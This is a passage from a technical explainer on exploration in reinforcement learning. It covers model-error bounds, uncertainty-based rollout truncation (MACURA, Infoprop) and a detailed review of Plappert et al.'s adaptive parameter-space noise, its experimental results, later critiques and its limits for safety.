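$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - C.$$

$C$ is the most by which the model can overestimate the policy. The bound on it comes from an earlier paper on simulated *rollouts*, which are sequences of steps generated by the model. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, proved that

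$$C = 2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sup_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{E}} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward, $T$ is the planning horizon, $\mathcal{E}$ is the region in which the agent uses the model, and $\hat p$ is the model's approximation of the true dynamics $p$. The distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that $\hat p$ and $p$ assign to the same event. If $\Delta = 0.01$, the model's probability for any next-step event is within one percentage point of the true probability.

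The inner sum accounts for errors that carry over from earlier steps. A mistake at step 3 puts the simulation in the wrong state at step 4 and every later step, so the possible error at step $t$ is $(t+1)\Delta$. The table below gives the bound for $\Delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Simulated steps | Highest possible return | Bound on the overestimate |
|---|---|---|
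| 10 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 53.6 |

With ten times as many steps, the bound is about fifty times as large. At 100 steps, a policy with a nearly perfect score in the model could be almost worthless in reality, even though the model is never off by more than one percentage point.

This is a worst case, which assumes the largest error at every step. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found that errors in long rollouts do not always grow exponentially. Their growth depends on whether the policy can react to the simulated state or follows a fixed list of actions. For example, a policy that steers a car back towards the middle of the road also does so when a simulation error has moved the car off-centre.

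The bound also grows with the size of the possible outcomes. On the delivery robot's unknown route, the model missed an event that had a 5% probability, so $\Delta$ is at least 0.05, and one outcome was −200. The first term of the sum alone then allows an overestimate of $2 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 20$, and the actual overestimate was 10.4. A model that is accurate by ordinary standards can still be badly wrong about a plan's value if the event it misses is harmful enough.

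### Stopping simulated rollouts in time

An engineer can reduce $C$ by shortening the horizon, but then the agent may not anticipate danger, as with the car on the slippery road. In these papers, the RWTH Aachen group prefers to limit $\mathcal{E}$, the region in which the agent uses the model.

Their agents repeatedly act in the real environment for a while, fit an ensemble to the data, simulate many rollouts from real states they have visited, and train their policy on the simulated steps. The true dynamics are unknown, so the group cannot calculate $\Delta$ directly and uses the ensemble's disagreement instead. The 2024 algorithm, MACURA, ends a rollout as soon as disagreement passes a threshold and discards the step that passed it. To set the threshold, it measures disagreement after the first step of every rollout, takes the 95th percentile, averages it over training and multiplies it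 by a factor the engineer chooses. No rollout lasts longer than ten steps.

Small errors can still add up inside the trusted region. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this in a method called Infoprop. They point out that the usual way of simulating with an ensemble, which picks one network at random for each step, confuses the two kinds of uncertainty in the other direction. The networks' disagreement enters the simulation as if it were randomness in the world, so the simulated futures spread out too much. Infoprop removes this extra spread and keeps track of how much information has been lost. For a single quantity with environmental variance $\sigma^2$ and disagreement $D$, the uncertainty that remains about the real next state, given the model's sample, is

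$$\frac{\sigma^2 D}{\sigma^2 + D}.$$

For the walking robot's tilt, this value is 0.004 on dry floor, 0.02 on gravel and 0.97 on wet tile. A simulation has to stop on the tile. It can continue on gravel because the robot has learned that terrain well, even though its tilt there is very random.

Infoprop ends a rollout when the loss at a single step is too large or when the total loss passes a second threshold, which is about the loss from 100 steps of the model's most precise predictions. Rollouts can therefore run for up to 100 steps where the model is accurate but end early elsewhere. On most of the simulated test tasks, rollouts were considerably longer than with earlier methods, and their data matched the real environment more closely.

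These thresholds control what the policy learns from, but they don't prevent the physical robot from stepping onto the tile. In fact, both algorithms add random noise to the agent's real actions, partly to enlarge the region where the model is reliable.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

A threshold on disagreement fails if all the networks make the same mistake. The delivery robot's hidden loss is a simple example. If the accident has a 5% chance of happening on each trip, there is a 36% chance that it has never happened in 20 trips. In that case, all the networks will predict a safe trip and their disagreement will be close to zero, because each one learns from a resampled copy of the same 20 trips, and resampling cannot produce an accident that is not in the data.

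*Biased Dreams* found a less obvious failure in agents that learn from camera images. These agents compress each image into a short internal code and predict how the code will change. The paper tested a widely used model of this kind on four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping leg. It compared the model's 50-step predictions, starting from both familiar and unfamiliar situations, with the results of the same actions in the simulator.

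In unfamiliar situations, disagreement between the networks started high, as it should, but quickly fell to the level of familiar situations, while the gap between the predicted and true body position kept growing. This is probably because the model's predictions drift back towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree. It is as if the walking robot simulated a slide on wet tile and, within a few steps, the simulation showed it walking normally on dry floor.

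The rollouts also systematically overestimated reward. By the time the model has been trained, the agent does well in most of the common situations, so a prediction that drifts towards them is too favourable. A rule that stops rollouts when disagreement is high could miss the problem, because most of the error builds up after disagreement has fallen. The evidence for this drift is partly visual, and the paper treats the drift as an observation rather than a definite finding. In models that work with joint angles and speeds, by contrast, predictions became visibly unstable and disagreement rose.

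### Harm to the learning process

Exploration can also damage the policy without damaging the robot. Many agents learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, and correct it towards a target that contains another of its own estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there. The data may come from an older policy or random exploration, and may not include $a'$ in $s'$. The agent then has to extrapolate the value of $a'$, and any error carries into the target. If this adds $\varepsilon$ to every target, the estimates settle at $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 10. The policy shifts towards actions whose values are overestimated, and the agent collects its next data by taking them.

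The MACURA paper measured this kind of instability on a simulated humanoid. Adding independent random noise to each action destabilised MBPO, an older algorithm that simulates for a preset number of steps regardless of uncertainty, but MACURA learned well with the same noise. Without noise, both were stable but reached only limited performance. A plausible explanation is that noise takes the agent to unusual states, and MBPO then runs simulations from those states into regions it models badly, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

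Other settings also made learning unstable. A loose threshold let the agent exploit errors in the model. A very tight one also caused instability, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that it left the agent with too narrow a range of data, so its value function overfitted. When they replaced their measure of disagreement with a less reliable one, learning diverged. Accurate simulated data is not enough to keep learning stable either. Infoprop's simulated data was more accurate, but learning was still unstable on the humanoid, and the Infoprop paper again attributes this mainly to an overfitted value function.

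All of this happened in simulation. On hardware, unstable learning could become a safety problem, because a robot that had learned to walk well might start falling again.

### The case against avoiding uncertainty

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* that an agent too averse to uncertainty will rarely find the best policy. They trained a simulated vehicle to avoid pedestrians and penalised uncertainty only at the end of training. The vehicle chose the action that minimised a total that included the uncertainty of its collision prediction, multiplied by a weight that rose during training from −50,000 to 200. A negative weight makes uncertainty attractive, so the vehicle sought out unfamiliar encounters early on and avoided them later. The early phase was acceptable only because the pedestrians were simulated. In new situations,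 the finished policy had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty.

The MACURA paper similarly objects that penalizing uncertainty can stop the region of reliable predictions from growing. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) adds that an agent restricted to policies it can already certify as safe may never find the best one. Its method keeps the bonus for uncertainty but estimates safety pessimistically.

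Avoiding uncertainty can also be unsafe later, as when the walking robot that has always kept off wet tile finds no other route. How strongly this favors exploration depends on whether the agent has a harmless way to test the hazard. The car can brake hard well before it reaches the wall, but the delivery robot has no similar test because nothing about an ordinary trip reveals the 5% risk of loss. It can learn about the loss only by suffering it, and it would need 59 trips for a 95% chance of that happening at least once. For hazards like this, more exploration is a poor way to learn, and the warning has to come from another source, such as a map or a person who knows the route.

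## How parameter noise works

An exploration bonus steers an agent towards particular states. Many agents have no bonus and explore only because random noise changes what they do. Action noise makes new random changes to the walking robot's motor commands at every step. Parameter noise randomly changes the policy's weights instead, which changes the robot's behaviour in a consistent way for a whole episode. Plappert and colleagues worked out how to do this with deep neural networks.

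### One draw per episode

Let $\theta$ be all the policy's weights, several thousand numbers for a small network. The basic version of the method suits *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from data that a different policy collected. It repeats four steps.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent copies the policy and adds a random number to every weight: $\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
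2. It acts with the perturbed copy $\tilde\pi$ until the episode ends, without changing the noise.
3. It saves every state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience.
4. It trains the original weights $\theta$ on samples from the buffer, and makes a new perturbed copy for the next episode.

The fourth step works because the noise affects learning only through the data. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm Plappert and colleagues used for most of their robot simulations, learns a value function $Q(s,a)$ from whatever actions are in the buffer. It then adjusts the original policy towards actions with higher values, as it would with action noise, without having to assess whether the perturbed weights were better overall.

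Action noise turned the policy's command of 0.50 for the robot's knee into 0.63 on one visit to a state and 0.19 on the next. With parameter noise, one draw of the noise might change the command to 0.61, and the knee then receives 0.61 every time that state recurs in the episode. Similar states usually get similar changes.

Drawing one offset for each motor and keeping it for the episode would be a simpler way to be consistent, but *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this would generally cover the possible states and actions poorly. If the knee command is always 0.11 too high, the robot walks with a bent leg. Noise in the weights can raise the command in one posture and lower it in another, which may produce a different gait.

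### Earlier versions of the idea

*State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods* (Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber, 2008) explains the benefit with the example of a robot that must leave a labyrinth within a set time and drives straight ahead by default. Random nudges may free the robot from a wall, but it cannot determine which of the many nudges helped. If it instead veers slightly left at every wall throughout an episode and gets out, it has found a useful rule.

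Their method leaves the policy's weights alone and adds a separate exploration function to the action. The agent draws this function's parameters once per episode, and its output depends on the state. If the policy multiplies the state by a matrix $\Theta$ and the exploration function multiplies it by a random matrix $\hat\Theta$, then

$$a = \Theta s + \hat\Theta s = (\Theta + \hat\Theta)\, s,$$

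which is the same as adding noise to the weights. The equivalence holds only for linear policies. In a network with several layers, noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and the result is much harder to predict. Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber gave this kind of unpredictability as a reason for caution: even a small direct change to a policy's parameters can produce unforeseen and unstable behaviour. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later adapted the separate exploration function for robots.

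Other researchers did perturb the weights directly. Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration for Control*, sampled whole policies from a distribution over parameters. Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning*, connected this work to *evolution strategies*, an older family of methods that tries out random variants of a solution and moves towards the ones that score well. A modern version is in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. It perturbs the weights $n$ times, runs an episode with each perturbation $\varepsilon_i$, records the total reward $F_i$, and updates

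$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step.

This method needs no value function and is easy to spread over a thousand processors. But an episode of a thousand steps contributes only one number, its total reward, so the method needs a lot of data. On simulated robots, it needed up to ten times as much data as TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that learns from individual steps.

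Plappert and colleagues kept the noise in the weights and went back to learning from every step. OpenAI's announcement of their work, *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), acknowledges that others had already tried parameter noise with policy gradients. It describes the new contribution as showing that the technique works with deep networks, and with both off-policy algorithms and *on-policy* ones, which learn only from data collected by the policy they are training. These networks were much larger than the policy Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber used in 2008 to test their method on a simulated hand that learned to catch a ball. That policy connected three inputs directly to four outputs.

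### Why the network needs layer normalisation

Randomly perturbing thousands or millions of weights will probably break what a network has learned, according to Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*. They add that weights can differ drastically in how much they affect the output. Noise that hardly matters in one layer may therefore be far too strong in another.

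Plappert and colleagues deal with the differences between layers by *layer normalisation*. For a layer whose units output the numbers $h_1, \ldots, h_m$, it computes

$$\hat h_j = \frac{h_j - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{standard deviation}(h)}$$

and then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose three units normally output 2, 4 and 6. After normalisation, these become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If noise makes the outputs ten times as large, 20, 40 and 60, normalisation gives exactly the same three numbers, and the next layer receives its usual input. This is why one value of $\sigma$ can serve for the whole network.

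Normalisation controls the size of the outputs but not their pattern. If noise turns 2, 4 and 6 into 6, 4 and 2, the next layer receives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Those values are normal in size, but they could indicate that the robot is leaning the opposite way.

### Setting the amount of noise

It is hard to guess a good $\sigma$ for weights. Adding 0.05 to every weight has no obvious meaning in terms of knee movements, and its effect changes as the network learns. Plappert and colleagues therefore choose how much the *actions* should change and let the agent find the $\sigma$ that produces this change. At regular intervals, the agent measures a distance $d(\pi,\tilde\pi)$ between the original policy and a perturbed one, compares it with a target $\delta$, and updates

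$$\sigma \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.01\,\sigma & \text{if } d(\pi,\tilde\pi) \le \delta,\\ \sigma/1.01 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The noise grows by 1% if the perturbed policy acts too much like the original, and shrinks by about 1% if it acts too differently.

For DDPG, the distance is the root mean square difference between the two policies' actions:

$$d(\pi,\tilde\pi) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(\pi(s)_i - \tilde\pi(s)_i\big)^2\Big]}.$$

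Here $N$ is the number of action components, which is twelve for the walking robot. The agent estimates the expectation by running both networks on states saved in its replay buffer, so the measurement requires no new movement.

This distance makes parameter noise comparable with action noise. Gaussian action noise with standard deviation 0.2 changes each component of the action by a random amount with variance $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The average squared difference is therefore 0.04, and the distance is its square root, 0.2. Setting $\delta = 0.2$ makes parameter noise change the actions by the same root mean square amount.

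Games with a short list of possible moves need another measure, because an agent cannot subtract one move from another. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates a value for each move and picks the move with the highest value. Plappert and colleagues turn these values into probabilities and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To match an $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $|A|$ possible moves, they set the target to $-\log(1-\epsilon+\epsilon/|A|)$. With four moves and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.078.

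The rule changes $\sigma$ by only 1% per update, so halving it takes 70 updates. If training suddenly makes the policy twice as sensitive to its weights, the perturbed actions will overshoot the target for a while.

The delay may also matter for language models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, perturbed a model's weights before it attempted mathematics problems. They tried a rule of the same form, which set the noise for each batch of problems from the previous batch, even though that batch might have been much harder or easier. The trained model solved 75.1% of test problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 77.1% with constant noise and 74.7% with none. With a rule that set the noise from the current batch, it solved 79.5%. Bai and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the delay, but the second rule also used different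 signals (how similar two trial answers were and how confident the model was), so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### One scale for every weight

The rule adjusts a single number for the whole network. In a similar method, Lehman and colleagues picked a random direction for the perturbation and rescaled it until the outputs on recorded inputs changed by a chosen amount. They warn that a few highly sensitive weights may then account for most of the effect. Their better method divided the noise on each weight by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the outputs. They call these perturbations "safe" in the sense of preserving what the network can do, which is unrelated to physical harm.

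In *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018), Karino, Tanaka and colleagues argue that equal noise in all directions can be inefficient in a large network. Their method favours directions that have led to higher rewards, and switches to equal noise when all episodes score about the same. Without this switch, the noise could shrink to almost nothing before the agent found any reward. On a toy problem with rare rewards, the full method found the solution in every run, compared with 44 of 100 runs without the switch.

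A more recent method learns the scale of each weight's noise during training. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) applied it to two language models in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*. Their best version raised average scores on mathematics tests by 1 to 1.5 percentage points over standard training. The simpler 1.01 rule is still used. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses adaptive parameter noise in both of its policies, one for high-level and one for low-level decisions.

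### The on-policy version

An on-policy algorithm cannot simply train $\theta$ on data from $\tilde\theta$, because its formula for improving a policy assumes that the same policy collected the data. Plappert and colleagues solve this by treating the noise as part of the policy. The agent now optimises the centre $\phi$ of a cloud of possible weights, and aims for a high average reward across the cloud. After $N$ episodes, each with its own draw $\varepsilon^i$ from a standard normal distribution, it estimates the direction of improvement as

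$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi\big(a_t^i \mid s_t^i;\ \phi + \sigma\varepsilon^i\big)\,R_t^i,$$

where $R_t^i$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards in episode $i$. For each action, the formula asks how a change in the weights would have made that action more likely. It evaluates this at the perturbed weights that produced the action, and then moves the centre of the cloud accordingly. Actions that led to more reward count for more.

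This version still draws each action at random from a distribution, so the robot would not always act the same way when a state recurred. The weight noise shifts that distribution for a whole episode. For TRPO, Plappert and colleagues also reshape the noise and scale it down if necessary, so that the average KL divergence between the policies with and without noise stays within a limit.

### What a matched average does not limit

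The formula does not imply that parameter noise with $\delta = 0.2$ is about as risky as action noise of 0.2. The following argument is an analysis of the distance measure, not a finding of Plappert and colleagues.

Suppose the perturbed policy's actions differ from the original's by 0.1 in 99% of the recorded states and by 1.74 in the other 1%. Then

$$d = \sqrt{0.99 \times 0.1^2 + 0.01 \times 1.74^2} = \sqrt{0.0099 + 0.0303} \approx 0.20.$$

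On a scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 1.74 is almost a complete reversal, such as a change from 0.87 to −0.87. Under Gaussian action noise with the same average, a difference this large would be 8.7 standard deviations from the centre, which in practice never happens.

The average limits how often large differences can occur. If $d = 0.2$, the share of recorded commands that differ by $c$ or more is at most $0.04/c^2$.

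| Difference in a command | Most that $d = 0.2$ allows | Gaussian action noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 25% | 4.6% |
| 1.0 or more | 4% | About 1 in 1.7 million |
| 2.0 (complete reversal) | 1% | Practically never |

The left column of percentages is a worst case, and a typical perturbed network may be far from it. We can't tell from the rule whether it is, because the rule uses only the average.

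The measured distance is also an average over recorded states, so large differences in rare states barely affect it. Suppose only one in a thousand recorded states is at the top of a staircase. If the perturbed policy reversed every motor command there, from one extreme to the other, this would add just 0.004 to the mean square of 0.04. The distance would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, and the agent would cut the noise by 1%. The average excludes states that the robot has never visited. If the robot has never been on wet tile, the noise could have any effect there without changing the measured distance.

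Also, $\sigma$ describes the noise distribution, not any particular draw. One common implementation for DDPG measures the distance on a second copy of the policy with fresh noise, so it never checks the copy that controls the robot. An unlucky parameter-noise draw lasts the whole episode, up to a thousand steps, whereas an unlucky action-noise draw lasts a fiftieth of a second.

Because the agent fixes the noise before the episode, an engineer could first run the exact perturbed policy on all recorded states and reject it if its command differs too much from the original policy's in any of them. For unfamiliar states, the robot could run both networks at every step and keep each command within, say, 0.4 of the original. That would limit the change in every state, but at the edge of a stair a change of 0.4 may be enough to cause a fall, and the original command may itself be wrong.

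### Agents that got stuck

According to OpenAI's announcement, the noise in a DQN agent's network was sometimes so extreme in early experiments that the agent kept repeating the same action. Salimans and colleagues had seen the same problem with evolution strategies on Atari, where randomly perturbed networks in some games tended to choose one action whatever was on the screen. They largely solved it with another form of normalisation, which made the network respond more to small changes in the image.

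Plappert and colleagues originally gave the DQN agent a separate output that represented its policy explicitly. While preparing the code for release, they found that the agent did about as well without it, probably because they had since changed how they rescaled the noise. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning algorithms can fail silently, and that people may then build elaborate solutions around a bug they have missed.

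In the Atari experiments, the agent with parameter noise also used a little action noise, choosing a random move 1% of the time to avoid getting stuck. It can get stuck because its behavior is consistent, which is also what makes parameter noise useful. If a perturbed policy presses against a wall and nothing in the state changes, it will keep choosing the same action until the episode ends. This wastes an episode in a video game, but a robot would keep driving its motors against the wall.

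## What Plappert et al. found in continuous control

Plappert and colleagues tested parameter noise on two sets of simulated robot tasks. It made a clear difference on only one of the tasks that gave a reward at every step. On the tasks with rare rewards, agents trained with parameter noise solved two that agents trained with action noise or no noise could not.

### Tasks with a reward at every step

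The first set had seven standard tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motors, run forward. The learning algorithm was DDPG. It trained for a million steps in each of four conditions:

- no noise;
- Gaussian action noise of 0.2;
- correlated action noise of 0.2, where each draw stays close to the last, so that a push lasts for several steps;
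- adaptive parameter noise with a matching target of 0.2.

Layer normalisation helped even without parameter noise, but all four used it, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Plappert and colleagues switched the noise off every 10,000 steps and scored the policy over 20 episodes.

Parameter noise clearly performed best on HalfCheetah. In the other three conditions, the runner soon settled into flipping onto its back and wriggling forward. This gait is a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a very different gait would be better. The agent with parameter noise started out the same way but kept trying other behaviours and soon found a better one. Early in training, it scored about 3,000, compared with 1,500 for ordinary action noise, according to OpenAI's announcement. Correlated action noise, which makes each push last longer, also did far worse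 than parameter noise, so longer pushes alone do not explain the gain.

On the other six tasks, the four conditions gave similar results, and agents often learned good policies without any noise. Plappert and colleagues conclude that these tasks need little exploration because the reward already guides the agent. Scores on the two pole-balancing tasks were very erratic because a tiny change in the policy can topple the pole, though parameter noise was the most stable condition on the harder of the two. Only one task in this first set therefore provides evidence of better exploration.

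### Tasks with rare rewards

The second set is a better test. Its five tasks had 500-step episodes and gave no reward until the agent had made substantial progress. Each condition used five random seeds, and the noise was 0.6 instead of 0.2.

| Task | What earns a reward | Result with DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| SparseCartpoleSwingup | Swinging a pole up past a set height | Only parameter noise learned a successful policy |
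| SparseMountainCar | Driving a weak car up a hill | Only parameter noise learned a successful policy |
| SparseDoublePendulum | Getting a two-part pendulum upright | Easy in general, even without noise |
| SparseHalfCheetah | Running past a set distance | Agents found the reward but never learned a successful policy |
| SwimmerGather | Swimming to targets, some of which carry a penalty | Every condition failed |

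In CartpoleSwingup and MountainCar, agents without parameter noise never found any reward. Every reward in their replay buffers was zero, so the data gave them no basis for choosing one action over another.

MountainCar suggests why parameter noise helped. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth, pushing in the direction it is already moving. Independent random pushes speed the car up about half the time and slow it down the other half. Correlated noise pushes for longer, but in a direction unrelated to the car's motion. A perturbed network responds to the state, so a single random perturbation can, by chance, make it push with the motion for a whole episode. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

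The two tasks that only parameter noise solved were also small. Each has one motor, and the state is four numbers in one task and two in the other. SparseHalfCheetah has six motors, and there the agent found the reward but did not learn from it. SwimmerGather has only two motors but a state of 33 numbers. These results show that parameter noise can find rewards that action noise misses, but not that it does so reliably on complex robots.

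Plappert and colleagues say that parameter noise is not guaranteed to improve exploration and recommend checking the benefit case by case. OpenAI was more confident in its announcement, saying that the method "very rarely decreases performance" and was worth trying on any problem.

### Other algorithms and games

With the on-policy algorithm TRPO, parameter noise reduced the differences between runs on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, and made learning more consistent on three tasks with rare rewards. Standard TRPO learns how much to randomise its actions, so the improvement did not come only from correcting a badly chosen amount of action noise.

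Two further tests used DQN. In the first, a chain of states had a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. Parameter noise explored better than $\epsilon$-greedy here, but the chain suits it because the best policy is to move the same way in every state. The second test used 21 Atari games with three seeds each. Plappert and colleagues report that parameter noise clearly beat $\epsilon$-greedy on 8 games and did about as well on the rest. In their final scores, with exploration switched off, parameter noise had a higher median on 8 games, a lower one on 11 and an equal one on 2. Most of the 11 losses were small, but on Solaris it scored 400 against 720 for $\epsilon$-greedy. Parameter noise also beat evolution strategies on 15 of the 21 games while using a twenty-fifth of the data.

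### When noise in the actions works better

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, analysed when each kind of exploration needs less data. Their parameter search is a black-box method that, like evolution strategies, learns only from each episode's total reward. Their action search perturbs an action, estimates whether the change helped, and uses the policy's known structure to work out how to adjust the weights.

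Suppose the policy has $d$ parameters, an action has $p$ components and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The methods stop when the *gradient*, which shows how small changes in the weights affect the total reward, is close to zero. If its squared length has to be at most $\epsilon$, the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3} \ \text{ for parameter search}, \qquad \frac{p^2 H^4}{\epsilon^4} \ \text{ for action search}.$$

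Parameter search becomes harder as the network grows, because there are more directions to try. The difficulty of action search does not depend on the size of the network, but it increases with longer episodes, because the effect of a single action is harder to isolate.

Their experiments followed this pattern. Action search learned faster than parameter search in a one-step task, recognising handwritten digits with a network of 21,840 parameters. With linear policies on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, action search did better in short episodes and parameter search did better in longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tried.

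In *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), Vemula, Sun and Bagnell give a simpler condition: exploring in action space is better when

$$d > p \times H,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters needed to solve the task. Walker2D has six motors and episodes of 1,000 steps, so $p \times H = 6{,}000$. A linear policy that maps its 17 state variables to six motor commands has only 102 weights, which favours parameter search. The condition is only a rough guide. In a test where it predicted a crossover at about 100 steps, parameter search did not pull ahead until 160.

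The condition also fails for MountainCar. Plappert and colleagues used a network with about 4,400 weights there, while $p \times H$ is only 500, so action noise should have done much better. Instead, it never found the reward. If $\epsilon$ and the constants are ignored, the 2019 bounds favour parameter search whenever $d < pH^2$. This holds for MountainCar, where $pH^2$ is 250,000.

Neither analysis fits the experiment well. DDPG with parameter noise learns from every step, so it is not a black-box search. The theory is also about how many samples are needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. In MountainCar, the gradient is nearly zero from the start, because similar policies earn no reward either, and the hard part is getting away from that point. The theory is therefore a good reason not to expect parameter noise to do best on every task, but it does not predict which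 of these tasks parameter noise will solve.

### How parameter noise has fared since

Later comparisons have been less favourable. Zhang and van Hoof (2021), in *Deep Coherent Exploration for Continuous Control*, tested the method on simulated robots with three newer algorithms and ten seeds. It did poorly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a successor to TRPO that stops an update once the policy has changed by a certain amount. Zhang and van Hoof suggest that parameter noise made the updates more erratic, so training reached this limit after fewer steps. However, the comparison was somewhat uneven because ordinary PPO started with action noise of about 0.6, while the versions with parameter noise had only 0.1.

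Two design changes improved their own method. The first lets the noise drift slowly during an episode, which worked better than fixing it for the whole episode or redrawing it at every step. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar result from earlier work on simulated and real control tasks. The second perturbs only the last layer of the network. In a separate test with a related kind of parameter noise, this worked considerably better than perturbing every layer, possibly because noise in the early layers affects the actions in ways that are hard to control.

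Zhang and van Hoof also tried versions of HalfCheetah and Walker2D with rare rewards, and every PPO variant failed. They conclude that random noise of any kind should be used only where rewards are frequent. This conclusion is too broad given the results on MountainCar and CartpoleSwingup, but it is consistent with DDPG's failure on SparseHalfCheetah.

Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, found that parameter noise usually did worse than the unmodified algorithm with two on-policy methods. With three off-policy methods, including DDPG, noise-based exploration helped little or not at all on the two most complex robots. They attributed the poor results to the method's origins in Atari games, overlooking its success on HalfCheetah. Like Zhang and van Hoof, they were promoting a rival method, so their settings may not have shown parameter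 noise at its best. Still, both groups found similar weaknesses, which makes it hard to accept the summary by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, in their 2026 work on language models, that noise held fixed for an episode has "consistently matched or outperformed" action noise in continuous control.

Action noise has also improved. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, compared 50 exploration strategies in 6,000 training runs with a simulated robot arm and hand. Most of the strategies used *coloured noise*, which is action noise correlated over time. White noise is independent at every step, pink noise is moderately correlated and red noise is strongly correlated. The slowest learner was gSDE, the method for robots that adds a separate, state-dependent exploration function to the action. Pink and red noise learned faster than white noise on average, but most of this gain came from one easy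 task, and no strategy had a significantly higher final success rate than white noise. López and Cruz did not test Plappert and colleagues' method, so the gSDE result is evidence against a closely related method, not against parameter noise itself. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) compares seven kinds of action noise but does not test parameter noise.

Parameter noise still has advantages in some settings. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) studies the control of very large populations of similar agents. On standard problems, parameter noise and action noise did about equally well after tuning, although parameter noise was more sensitive to its scale. On some problems where the outcome also depends on how the whole population acts, learning was slower with action noise. The later evidence supports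 testing parameter noise case by case more than OpenAI's recommendation to try it on anything.

### What the experiments cannot show about safety

None of these experiments measured safety, and Plappert and colleagues did not count falls, collisions or any other failures during training. On HalfCheetah, the simulated robot could flip onto its back without any penalty except slower progress, and the agent with parameter noise did this too before it found a better gait. A flip like that might have broken a real robot. Only SwimmerGather penalised the agent for reaching the wrong places, and no agent learned that task.

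The published scores are also a poor measure of safety during learning. A million steps of HalfCheetah make up about 1,000 training episodes with noise, but the learning curves come from separate episodes without it. If one robot fell in 300 of its training episodes and another in none, their curves could look the same. Switching off the noise makes sense for judging a finished policy. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to learn with randomness and then deploy a policy without it, partly because random controllers are less safe.

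The Atari experiments, whose learning curves do include the noise, show that a method can look better or worse depending on whether the noise is on. In Breakout, the agent with parameter noise scored higher than the $\epsilon$-greedy agent during training, probably because random moves spoil an agent's aim at the ball. With exploration switched off, the agent trained with parameter noise scored slightly lower, 390.5 against 406.

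The experiments did not measure or vary uncertainty about the dynamics either. Each simulator's physics stayed the same throughout training, and DDPG has no dynamics model whose uncertainty could be measured. Bai and colleagues point to theoretical work that treats parameter noise as an approximation to *posterior sampling*, in which an agent draws one plausible hypothesis and acts on it for an episode. In true posterior sampling, the draws become more alike as data accumulate. Plappert and colleagues' rule for DDPG instead keeps the average change in the actions near a fixed target, regardless of what the agent knows. The noise would change a walking robot's actions about as much, on average, on its thousandth crossing of a room as on its first.

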